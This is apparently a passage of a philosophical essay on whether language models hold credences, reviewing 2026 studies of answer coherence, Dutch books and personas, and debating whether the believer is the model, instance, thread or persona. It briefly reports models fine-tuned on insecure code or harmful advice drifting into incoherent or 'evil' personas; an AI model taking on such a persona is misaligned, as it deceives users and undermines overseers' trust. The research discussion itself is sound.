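Researchers are also experimenting with models that learn during use. PERK, one method that Geng and colleagues cite, encodes a long text in a small set of extra weights when the model receives it. The memory systems that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for their assistants store text instead.

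If an assistant kept such adjustments between conversations, L1 would not hold for it, because two copies given the same prompt could be in different states. Opening a new conversation would no longer restore the old answers. The model's changes would last as people's do, but they would not necessarily be changes of belief, since a model could learn a role this way as easily as a fact.

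## Sixteen questions and a single degree of belief

Roles, earlier answers and long conversations can all change what a model says, so any one answer is a poor guide to its credence. Researchers can ask many different questions that depend on the same unknown fact and check whether one credence accounts for all the answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with 16 questions and nine models. A good fit would be evidence against M3, the premise that a model whose answers shift with the prompt has nothing else to anchor a credence.

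### What the models had to judge

There were 500 cases in each of three settings:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a short profile of a patient from a US health survey, such as a 70-year-old man who reports no diabetes or high blood pressure. The unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. The model reads a game from the point of view of one innocent player. The unknown fact is whether a particular other player is a werewolf.
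- **Social science.** The model reads what participants saw in two versions of a survey experiment. The unknown fact is whether version A produces a higher average response than version B.

One of the 16 prompts asked for a probability between 0 and 1. Two offered five options, either phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely" or ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. Of the rest, four gave a probability threshold for acting, four gave the relative severity of the two possible mistakes, and four offered a bet. Each prompt contained the full description of the case and told the model to give its reasoning before its answer.

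### A hidden number behind the answers

The variable z is the model's degree of belief, in one particular case, that the unknown fact is true. Nobody can observe z directly, so Smolin and Wilder infer it from the answers with a statistical model.

They assume that the probability a language model reports varies randomly around z. (They use a beta distribution with mean z, which keeps the reports between 0 and 1.) For a decision, they assume that the chance of acting rises with z:

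logit Pr(act) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0 and logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)).

Each decision prompt has its own α and β. The larger β is, the more abruptly the language model switches from not acting to acting as z rises. Its decision threshold for a prompt is the z at which it is equally likely to act or not, which occurs when logit(z) = −α/β. A similar rule covers the questions with five options.

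The strong assumption is that, once we know z, knowing one answer doesn't help us predict another. If a model based its bets on one opinion about a patient and its screening decisions on another, no single z could account for both.

Smolin and Wilder used about four fifths of the cases to estimate α, β and the other constants. In the remaining cases, they inferred z from the answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 withheld decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the withheld probability answers.

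### How well one number predicted the rest

Concordance and R² measure how accurate the predictions are. Concordance is the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order, where each pair is two cases in which a model answered the same question differently. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain.

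Highly capable models had concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60% and 90%. The weaker models did much worse, though Smolin and Wilder plot their scores without stating figures. In those models, the chance of acting still rose with z, but only weakly and noisily.

Giving each prompt its own α and β is generous, because it lets a model misread every instruction in its own way. In a stricter test, all the prompts with terms attached shared one α and one β, and the threshold τ came from the instructions:

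logit Pr(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

Smolin and Wilder then predicted kinds of answers they had not used to estimate the constants. For example, they predicted bets after fitting only thresholds and costs, and answers in Werewolf after fitting only the other two settings. For the most capable models, the predictions still had a concordance close to 1 and an R² of about 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for the weaker models lost much more accuracy.

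Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, which hardly improved the predictions. For the best models, the reported probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of a z inferred from all the other answers. This partly answers Keeling and Street's worry that a model's stated confidence may only imitate the way people talk, since we would have no reason to expect mere imitation to predict whether the model accepts a bet.

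### Incompatible answers from one degree of belief

The 12 decisions with terms attached form four groups of three, and the three prompts in a group call for the same action. In the kidney setting, one group says:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third.
- Failing to screen a patient who has the disease costs twice as much as screening one who does not.
- A bet wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

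With the second prompt, the expected loss is 2z if the model doesn't screen and 1 − z if it does, so it should screen when z > 1/3. The bet is worth 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1 points on average, which is also positive when z > 1/3. Anyone who wants the best average result should therefore act in all three cases or in none.

If z is 0.40, the model should screen the patient under both of the first two prompts and accept the bet, which is worth 0.2 points on average. But if it follows the first two prompts correctly and accepts bets only when z is above 0.50, it will probably report a probability of about 40%, screen the patient under both prompts and turn down the bet. Someone who only wanted the most points would not give all of these answers.

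One z can still predict all of them. With β = 4 for every prompt, the formula gives these chances:

| z | Screens, given the threshold or the costs | Accepts the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 76% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 99% | 84% |

The contradiction appears mainly when z is between one third and one half, and an observer who knows the model's threshold for bets can predict it. Conversely, if a model screens a patient but declines the bet, its z is probably in that range. The approach would fail if a model accepted bets on some patients it thought healthy and declined them on others it thought ill, with no pattern.

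In this example, the framing changes the threshold for acting but not the degree of belief. A mentalist can give the same defense of people who answer the disease problem inconsistently. Smolin and Wilder note that reluctance to bet could reflect risk aversion. A model that accepts a bet at 2 to 1 only when z > 0.50 behaves as if losing a point mattered twice as much as gaining one.

Of the three models plotted, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B had actual thresholds that depended on the framing, and weaker models often needed a higher z to act when the action was a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, showed little of either effect, and its thresholds came closest to the instructions.

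Contradictory answers are therefore weaker evidence against a credence than they seem, for both people and models. How much they count against it depends on whether they follow a pattern that a single credence can explain.

### Several lines of reasoning about one case

Models that reason before answering don't always reason the same way, because chance affects which tokens they produce. To see how much the reasoning matters, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, think about 30 cases in each setting. For each case they did the following:

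1. They asked how likely the unknown fact was and told the model to write out its reasoning, without asking for a number. They did this five times from the same starting point.
2. They copied each of the five reasoning texts into five separate conversations.
3. In each conversation they asked for a probability.

This gives 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities per model and setting. Probabilities that followed the same reasoning text were more alike than those that followed different texts about the same case, so the reasoning made a difference. The shared text explained about half of the variation within a case.

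Suppose a model's probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 0.14. If half the variance comes from the reasoning, the average probability varies between reasoning texts with a standard deviation of about 0.10, and the probabilities that follow a single text vary around their average by the same amount.

In a second experiment, for each case, the models answered all 16 questions after each of 20 reasoning texts. Smolin and Wilder predicted some answers from other answers given after the same text, or from answers given after a different text about the same case. Predictions based on answers after a different text were usually better than chance, but those based on answers after the same text were generally more accurate, sometimes much more so.

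The figure covers only differences between answers about the same case and leaves out everything those answers have in common, so it does not show that half of a model's belief lies in the weights and half in the context. If the average probability in the example above varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 0.30, the reasoning text accounts for only about 9% of all the variation, since 0.0098 / (0.09 + 0.0196) ≈ 0.09. Most of the rest comes from the profiles and from how the weights process them.

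A better account is that the weights supply a general way of judging patients, the profile supplies the evidence, and the reasoning moves the result up or down in a particular instance. The reasoning texts add no outside evidence, so two instances with the same weights and prompt can end up with different degrees of belief by chance. This difference gives L3 some support. But the instances differ less than strangers would, since one instance's answers still help predict another's.

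Some of the agreement after a shared text may also come from a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, which Gemma 3 12B showed in the latitude experiment. If a reasoning text ends with "kidney disease seems unlikely", later answers could stay close to that statement. The main experiment largely avoids this problem because the model reasoned separately before each of the 16 answers.

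### How much the case description explains

All 16 prompts about a patient contain the same profile, so any system that processes the profile the same way each time will give consistent answers. Suppose a model uses only the patient's age, and it reports a higher probability and screens and bets more readily if the patient is older. A single z would predict all of its answers, but that z would be just a measure of the patient's age.

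The result therefore doesn't show that a model has a standing credence about the patient, whom it had presumably never heard of before the prompt. As with Ana and Ben, the job applicants, everything specific to the case is in the context. But the weights persist between prompts, and they turn the same profile into roughly the same degree of confidence, whether the question is about a percentage, a screening decision or a bet. This resembles a conditional credence, cr(disease | profile), which exists before the question and outlasts the answer, as M1 requires. It counts against M3, at least for strong models.

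Two further experiments would show how much the profile explains. The first would list the same facts in a different order and check whether z changes. Smolin and Wilder changed the questions but not the descriptions, and in the criminal cases the order of the evidence affected both people and models. The second would predict one model's answers from another model's z. If those predictions were as accurate as ones from the model's own z, z would measure how strongly the profile points to disease, and we would learn little from it about the particular model.

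### Would a calculator pass the test?

A medical risk calculator calculates a patient's risk from their profile, and a simple program could compare that risk with any threshold or betting odds. That one number would perfectly predict the program's outputs, yet few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill.

In an essay on his Substack, Wilder agrees that predictability is not enough. He argues that a system has beliefs only if we can predict it by treating it as an agent that is at least somewhat rational. He thinks some standard of rationality is necessary because any behaviour would fit some sufficiently strange set of beliefs and desires. This is why the statistical model requires the chance of acting to rise with z.

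The calculator meets that requirement too, so a defender of the test needs another criterion, such as the range of questions a system can answer. A language model can make judgments about patients, liars in a party game and survey experiments, and it can answer questions in forms that nobody programmed. For someone who thinks that having beliefs means behaving in a rationally predictable way, this range may separate the model from the calculator.

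A mentalist also requires a state that causes the answers. Predicting the answers can't show whether a model computes anything like z to produce them, or whether 16 separate processes happen to agree. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that those results are evidence of belief.

### Probabilities that do not fit together

A model whose choices follow its stated probabilities can still state probabilities that contradict one another. Philosophers and economists test for this with a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Someone who assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to the only two possible outcomes should be willing to pay 1.10 for two tickets, one of which will pay 1 and the other nothing. A set of probabilities is coherent if it does not allow a Dutch book.

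Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would get a rating of 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three rules:

- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- The probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 1.
- A rating of at least 95% can't be more likely than a rating of at least 90%.

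When each question came in a separate conversation, a Dutch book was possible in over half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. The rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B when the questions came in one conversation. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across conversations.

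That conclusion would support M3, and it concerns events for which no case description determined the answers. But the answers within a conversation may be consistent only because the earlier ones are visible. The count for separate conversations is also hard to interpret, because any mismatch, however small, allows a Dutch book. A model that gives the same event a probability of 0.60 in one conversation and 0.61 in another has broken the first rule, and the difference could be due to random sampling.

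Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of the mismatches. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about 14 events that might happen the next day, each in a separate session. For each set of 14 answers, they computed the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two events that couldn't both happen, and 0.8167 to the event that one or the other would. The first two add up to 0.7833, so a bettor who split the stake equally over three bets would gain (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 ≈ 0.011 whatever happened.

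This profit is also the smallest amount d such that changing each probability by at most d could make the answers coherent. It averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS 120B, the most coherent model, so corrections of about 0.2 percentage points would have been enough. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, it averaged 0.199, or about 20 points. It would be reasonable to call GPT-OSS's answers a set of credences with small errors, but 20 points is too large to count as a small error.

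Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant notes to GPT-OSS's prompts. The person asking might mention having had coffee, having a phone battery at 70% or feeling optimistic about the stock. Most of the notes made the answers less coherent, in some cases by roughly a factor of ten. Even if the model took optimism about the stock as evidence, its 14 probabilities should still have fit together. Chance explains little of the original incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly removed that incoherence.

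So the prompt does cause some incoherence between conversations, even in a nearly coherent model. How much this incoherence matters depends on its size, which varied by a factor of about 100 across Andrews and Sarkar's models.

Answers about plain matters seem steadier. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue that varying answers often come from ambiguous questions or from indifference between the options. They wrote 175 clear questions with either high stakes or an obvious good answer, and put each one to every model 20 times. Another model sorted the replies into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question on average. These models also did very well on 20 short factual questions that came with a promised reward, a threat or neither.

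Graham and colleagues don't claim that these models are coherent, because their method detects only glaring contradictions. It found such contradictions in models with extra training on narrow tasks. One version of GPT-4.1, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was, while the ordinary version gave one. So fixed weights don't guarantee steady answers, because some weights produce different characters in different conversations.

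### Probabilities that do not fit the choices

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probability contains everything the model uses to decide. Wilder also co-wrote this study. Four models estimated the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate context they diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

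Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% probability of having a condition, but diagnoses it in one group and rules it out in the other. If the patients it diagnosed have the condition more often, its choices contained information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Knowing the choice as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, and about 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

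Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on z and found little leftover information in capable models. They had inferred z partly from the decision they were checking, which made this result more likely. But both results are consistent with a stated probability being a good but imperfect measure of whatever guides a model's choices.

Yamin and colleagues also tested the rule that a probability should equal its average over the possible answers to a further question. If a model estimates that half of a group of patients smoke, and that the risk is 30% for smokers and 10% for others, its estimate for a patient from that group should be 20%. The models broke this rule by more than ordinary statistical predictors did, and the models whose choices best matched their probabilities did not necessarily follow it best. A model's probabilities can therefore guide its choices fairly well without being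 fully coherent.

Stakes can also change a stated probability. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), six small models first gave a probability from the evidence alone, then gave another in a fresh context that added the costs of the possible mistakes. If acting wrongly costs c₁ and wrongly failing to act costs c₂, the model should act when its probability is at least c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). The costs should affect this threshold but not the probability, because they are not evidence about whether the event will happen.

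When the models answered without reasoning, their probabilities moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. Shifts like this count against a stable credence. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Reasoning reduced these contradictions to 5–8% in three of the six models.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original probabilities and act on them. In the models that answered directly, the excess shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, even on subjects not in the training data. Training therefore partly determines how well a model keeps its probability when the stakes change. These models have at most 12 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

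Another test is whether a model responds to new evidence by changing its credence as much as Bayes' theorem requires, as a coherent believer should. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having models take in evidence. Some produced changes close to what the theorem requires, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong in places, so calculating correctly from them can make the results worse. A departure from Bayes' theorem may therefore be a sensible correction and need not mean that a model has no credences.

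Long interactions make updating worse. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state during strategic games with estimates read from their internal activity, and finds that updating deteriorated as the games went on. In the early rounds, the internal estimates followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the stated probabilities did, so some of the incoherence in stated probabilities may arise when a model puts its confidence into words.

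### No people have taken the same test

Smolin and Wilder point out that people also contradict themselves, respond to framing and break the rules of probability. But nobody has given people the 16 questions, so we can't say whether a concordance of 0.9 is high or low by human standards. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* finds that models break the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors, but it does not test whether one degree of belief predicts a whole set of choices.

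A human version of the test would be hard to design. If one person answered all 16 questions about a patient, carry-over from earlier answers could raise the score. Researchers could instead put each question to a different group and predict one group's average from the others, but averaging could make people look more coherent than they are individually.

Both designs favor people. The strong models scored high even though none of the 16 prompts showed them their other answers. That is a harder test than a person can take, because a person would remember earlier answers. For a fairer comparison, researchers could ask a person all 16 questions about a patient in one sitting, and ask a model all 16 in one context with its earlier answers in view.

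## One model in many conversations: whose credence is it?

Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to 16 separate prompts. In doing so, they treated all the answers as coming from one believer. With a human, it is usually obvious that there is one believer, because the same person gives every answer. But a model can take part in thousands of conversations at once, and it is less clear that one believer is answering in all of them.

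Suppose two people ask the same model, at the same moment, about a bridge due to open next year. One asks how likely it is to open then, and the model replies 0.8. The other asks what the chances are, and the model replies 0.5. We could say that one believer has contradicted itself or that two believers disagree. The choice matters for L3, the premise that changing a model's prompt resembles asking a differently situated subject.

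Assume that the conversations differ only in the wording of the question. If the first user had pasted in a builder's report saying that the work was nearly finished, there would be no puzzle, because one coherent believer can have cr(P) = 0.5 and cr(P | E) = 0.8.

### A bet that loses either way

A ticket pays 1 if the bridge opens next year and nothing if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that it will open should consider 0.80 a fair price for the ticket, and someone with a credence of 0.5 should consider 0.50 fair. A trader sells a ticket to the model in the first conversation for 0.80 and buys the same ticket from the model in the second for 0.50.

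| The model's gain | Bridge opens | Bridge doesn't open |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation: buys for 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Second conversation: sells for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| **Both together** | **−0.30** | **−0.30** |

This is a Dutch book because the two trades together guarantee a loss, but neither is a mistake by itself. At a credence of 0.8, the purchase has an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.80 = 0. At a credence of 0.5, the sale also has an expected gain of 0.

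If two neighbours, Maria and Tom, made the same trades, the trader would earn 0.30 from them, but nobody would call either of them incoherent, because they just disagree about the bridge. The sure loss shows incoherence only if one agent holds both prices, and we can't determine the number of agents from the arithmetic. The same condition applies to the Dutch books that Filbry and colleagues found across separate conversations.

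A company that covers the trades from both conversations loses 0.30 whatever the outcome, or 300 over 1,000 such pairs. But it would lose just as much if it employed Maria and Tom, so the loss doesn't show who believes what. It does give the company a reason to coordinate its trades, for instance by collecting all the estimates and trading only at their average of 0.65.

### The model, the instance and the thread

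In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers considers several answers to the question of who or what a user is talking to. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to the systems we talk to, a term that sets aside whether these are real beliefs. The same answers are available when we ask who or what holds a credence.

One candidate for the holder of the credence is the model itself, the mathematical function that the weights define. Beckmann and Butlin report three objections from Chalmers. A function is an abstract object that might never run on any machine, it doesn't change during a conversation, and even a running model behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent character.

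We can meet the first objection by talking about the model as it runs. The second has little force against the model as a bearer of standing credences, since M1 requires a state that lasts. The third restates prompt-dependence. If we reject the model as the believer because its answers vary, we have already counted prompt-dependence against it. We can't then treat the coherence of whatever we choose instead as a discovery, because we chose it for being coherent, which is one of Chalmers's five criteria for choosing.

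The hardware is a worse candidate for the holder of the credence. A company may process successive parts of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip works on many conversations at once. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers the search for a physical location futile.

That suggests the credence belongs to the instance, which is tied to one context window and not to a particular machine. On this view, the bridge case involves two believers who disagree.

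The instance view becomes awkward when a product switches models mid-conversation, as some do when a question needs more reasoning. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the last. Suppose the first model has a credence of 0.8 in the claim about the bridge, and the second, reading the same transcript after the switch, has a credence of 0.5. If the believer is the thread, it has lost a lot of confidence for no reason, whereas if the believer is the instance, one believer has replaced another.

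Beckmann and Butlin favour the instance here, because the second model can't take over the first one's attention cache. They compare the switch between models to an instant, non-rational replacement of someone's mental states. They allow that a person could conceivably survive brain surgery with that effect, but think it more plausible that a conversation with such a switch contains two minds, one after the other.

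### Does anything last from one word to the next?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any of these candidates persists as a subject. Birch's argument, as Beckmann and Butlin summarise it, relies on a common view about people, which is that someone remains the same person because their memories, beliefs, desires and character carry over from one moment to the next. In outline:

1. A subject persists only if enough of its mental states carry over.
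2. A language model works in separate steps, each of which produces one token.
3. Successive steps have only the transcript and similar weights in common.
4. That is too little to carry mental states over.
5. So no subject lasts from one step to the next, and a user who seems to be talking to one is under an illusion.

Shanahan and Singler describe the steps as so separate that if the program pauses in the middle of a sentence, the model does nothing until the program resumes. A figure such as "0.8" can take several tokens, so if Birch is right, there may be no single subject that produced all of it.

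Beckmann and Butlin reject the third step. The cache also connects one token to the next, and it can carry states that the transcript doesn't show, such as Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit". In a small experiment to test the cache's influence, they gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to act as "Aura", Chalmers's name for a character that claims to be conscious. Then they edited the cache without changing the text, shifting the stored activity for the model's own replies slightly towards that of an ordinary assistant. When they asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and a "language model" with the edited one.

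The experiment is preliminary, but it shows that the cache affects later answers even when the text stays the same. Birch could reply that the weights and the text already determine everything in the cache. If the program had deleted the edited cache and rebuilt it from the transcript, the edit should have disappeared, because the transcript didn't contain it. So only what the weights and the transcript can reproduce survives an interruption, which is close to what Birch claimed.

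An example from mental arithmetic helps to separate the two points. A woman working out 17 × 24 in her head remembers that 17 × 20 = 340 while she works out the rest. A phone call makes her forget the 340, so she works it out again. The 340 in her mind before the call was a real state that guided her next step, but only the problem and her knowledge of arithmetic lasted through the call.

The cache is therefore a good reply to Birch while it exists, but it doesn't show that anything lasts independently of the text. Beckmann and Butlin accept that we can describe a rebuilt cache either as a new instance reconstructing the old one's history or as a single instance continuing after an interruption. The difference hardly matters for a credence, since the rebuilt cache would support the same 0.8 about the bridge, apart from rounding.

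*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, answers Birch with Chalmers's analogy of an online shopping cart, which can remain the same cart while different machines handle it. The analogy shows that a virtual object can persist, but Birch's doubt is about mental states, which a shopping cart doesn't have.

Birch has since replied to Beckmann and Butlin. Whit, who is in a long-term relationship with an AI companion, quotes parts of the reply in a blog post, *The Formula*, but disagrees with it. Birch objects that continuing the same conversation as the same character is "clearly insufficient for persistence of mental states in many other contexts". For example, a ghostwriter who takes over a series of novels can continue the story without inheriting the first writer's beliefs. But if persistence depends on the exact internal states, a small change in the conditions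 under which the cache is rebuilt could end one subject and begin another. Birch expects people attached to a particular chatbot to come to fear such changes, and calls these "Ming vase cases".

Whit replies that some theories of the brain suggest human continuity is a construction too. Even if that is wrong, Birch's argument weakens the case for credences less than the case for persisting subjects. An instance could have a state that guides its next few answers about the bridge without being a subject that survives from one day to the next.

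### Characters as believers

Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates for the believer, both based on personas. A persona is a stable character with its own values, traits and beliefs, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. On the first proposal, the believer is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two believers. On the second, the believer is whatever machinery in the running model produces a given persona, so every conversation with Aura involves the same believer.

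The case for the second version rests partly on intuition. Suppose a user gets attached to Aura, loses their account, and prompts the same model back into the character in a new conversation. It is natural to say they have found Aura again.

Whose credence it is also depends on whether personas have natural boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. In one of the models, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between characters. That suggests a fairly simple structure, but personas could still blend into one another, as colours do. There is some evidence that models settle into a few distinct regions. For example, models trained on different kinds of harmful advice became "evil" in much the same way.

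Some roles are not personas in this sense. Beckmann and Butlin report that when a model plays a historical figure, its internal representations of what is true stay largely intact, whereas training that produces the evil persona changes them more broadly. A model playing a medieval astronomer may therefore still represent the Earth as orbiting the Sun.

Personas help explain why a model's answers about chakras changed after a mystical conversation. They don't help explain its two figures for the bridge, because the model is presumably acting as the helpful assistant in both conversations. We can count the persona in each conversation as a separate believer, which leaves two believers, or count the persona across conversations as one believer that has given two figures.

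Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar problem. Two users could tell Aura incompatible things about a recent event, and a single mind would then believe both. They answer that such a mind has many branches, and that disagreement between branches is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the different beliefs in both cases. This answer is good when users supply different information, but much weaker for the bridge, where the only difference in experience is the wording, "how likely" or "what are the chances".

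If training ever left a model with only one persona, Beckmann and Butlin add, the believer would in effect be the model again.

### Choosing the believer that predicts best

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose view Beckmann and Butlin also describe, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. They therefore look for entities whose behaviour we can predict from coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. They conclude that models fail this test and that instances do better.

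Suppose half of all conversations about the bridge produce 0.8 and half produce 0.5. If we attribute a credence of 0.65 to the model, we miss every answer by 0.15. If we attribute a separate credence to each instance, we miss none, but we need a new figure for every conversation and can get it only from the answer we wanted to predict. If "how likely" always produces the higher figure, we can keep the single credence of 0.65 and treat the wording as a bias of 0.15 up or down, as we might with a thermometer that reads too high in sunlight.

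A researcher could test these descriptions with bets. In separate fresh contexts, the researcher would present each wording and then offer the model the ticket for 0.70, without asking for a probability. If the instances have different credences, the model should buy after the first wording and refuse after the second. If it does the same after both, the wording probably affected only the reported number. Asking for the number before offering the bet would make the test poor, since the model may choose a bet to match the number it has just given.

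The experiments with shared reasoning texts showed that one instance's answers also help to predict another's, so treating instances as unrelated discards useful evidence.

Others think prediction isn't enough. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They find good evidence for the representations but consider the evidence for the dispositions inconclusive. They also locate representations in a model's temporary activity rather than in the more permanent weights that store what it has learned.

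A small language model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing the rules or the board. A probe could read from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. If such a model followed two games at once, it would represent the same square as black in one and white in the other. That wouldn't be a contradiction, because there are two boards. The two credences are about the same bridge, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

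In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and think in the ways characteristic of that belief, robustly and across a wide range of situations, whatever the internal machinery. Since it is uncertain whether AI systems feel anything, Schwitzgebel suggests the term "belief*" for the pattern without the feelings. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked and often relies on that fact when it is relevant to something else.

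Different conversations are different situations, so this kind of pattern belongs most naturally to the model. Schwitzgebel also allows for in-between cases, where only some of the dispositions are present. A model that always names Canberra as Australia's capital but wavers about the bridge would have a belief* about the capital and be an in-between case on the bridge.

### Can the model tell us?

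A model's opinion about its own identity is poor evidence. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, told Claude that he was having a similar conversation with another instance in a second window. Claude replied that the two were parallel instantiations of the same underlying patterns. But this reply came in the middle of a long philosophical conversation that encouraged such ideas.

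Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked five open models whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the model itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. They then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to. Versions that learned to identify with their weights said yes 70% of the time, and versions that learned to identify with one running process never did. If 1,200 dialogues can change the answer this much, the answer reflects the model's training and doesn't reveal where its credences are.

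### Rules that apply at one time

Philosophers have had similar disputes about people. Brian Hedden, in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), and Sarah Moss, in work published the same year, argue that the rules of rationality apply to a person at a single time. On their view, what I should believe now depends on my present state of mind, including my present evidence, and no basic rule requires me to agree with my past self.

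Hedden supports this with puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a traveller and makes two perfect copies. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the traveller, but it seems odd that the copies would have to settle that question before working out what to believe. The puzzle comes up routinely for models, because researchers often copy a conversation and continue each copy separately.

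On this view, a woman who gives the bridge 0.8 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday breaks no rule linking the two days, even if a trader profits from her. Her Monday and Tuesday selves are like Maria and Tom. But Hedden also holds that a body of evidence supports only one credence, so if she learned and forgot nothing in between, at least one of her answers was unreasonable.

The students who answered the disease problem twice did so about 50 minutes apart, so on this view they did not contradict themselves. A person's answers almost always come at different times, but the model gives its two answers about the bridge at the same moment. If the model is one agent, it is therefore incoherent even by this lenient standard. It avoids incoherence only if we count the instance in each conversation as a separate agent, or treat branches as we treat times, as Beckmann and Butlin suggest.

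But Hedden's and Moss's rules are about what is rational, while M1 is about what a credence is, so someone could accept the rules and still hold that a state must last to be a credence.

### One mind with several bodies of belief

A single mind may also hold separate sets of beliefs at the same time. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Different ones guided him in different situations, and he never used all three at once. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

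Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea into a theory of access to information. They describe a person with a table of what information is available to them for each kind of task, instead of a list of what they believe. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but they agree at once that "dreamt" is one. The spelling is available to them for checking the word but not for finding it.

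On this view, some framing effects in people are differences between fragments. A man may be optimistic about the bridge when he plans his commute and pessimistic when he thinks about public spending. Different prompts could likewise call up different fragments in a model. The two figures for the bridge would then belong to one believer, but neither would be its credence for all purposes.

A table with enough rows can describe any behaviour. If a model needed one row for "how likely", another for "what are the chances" and a third for a prompt with a typing error, the table would only list the model's answers. Fragments explain something when each covers a recognisable kind of situation and predicts many answers within it. A fragment for each persona might meet this standard, but one for each synonym does not.

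Lewis's story also shows how a person can repair a divided mind. Once both beliefs came up together, he could notice that they conflicted. A model's two conversations stay separate unless somebody copies one into the other or saves a note. Its fragments therefore last longer than a person's, even if it reasons well within each conversation.

### Belief that survives further information

Dies and colleagues took their stability scores from Hannes Leitgeb, who sets out the theory in *The Stability of Belief* (2017). Someone believes X if

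P(X | Y) > r for every Y that they regard as possible,

where P gives their credences, r is a threshold of at least one half, and a Y counts as possible if their beliefs don't rule it out.

What a person regards as possible can depend on the question. Suppose a woman's credence that a bridge will open next year is 0.8, with 0.2 for each quarter. If she is asked only whether it will open next year, she considers two possibilities, and with the threshold r at one half, she can believe that it will. If she is asked in which quarter it will open, if at all, she considers five equally likely possibilities. Given that it opens in the first quarter or not at all, the probability that it opens is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which doesn't exceed the threshold. She therefore no longer counts as believing that the bridge will open next year, although her credences haven't changed.

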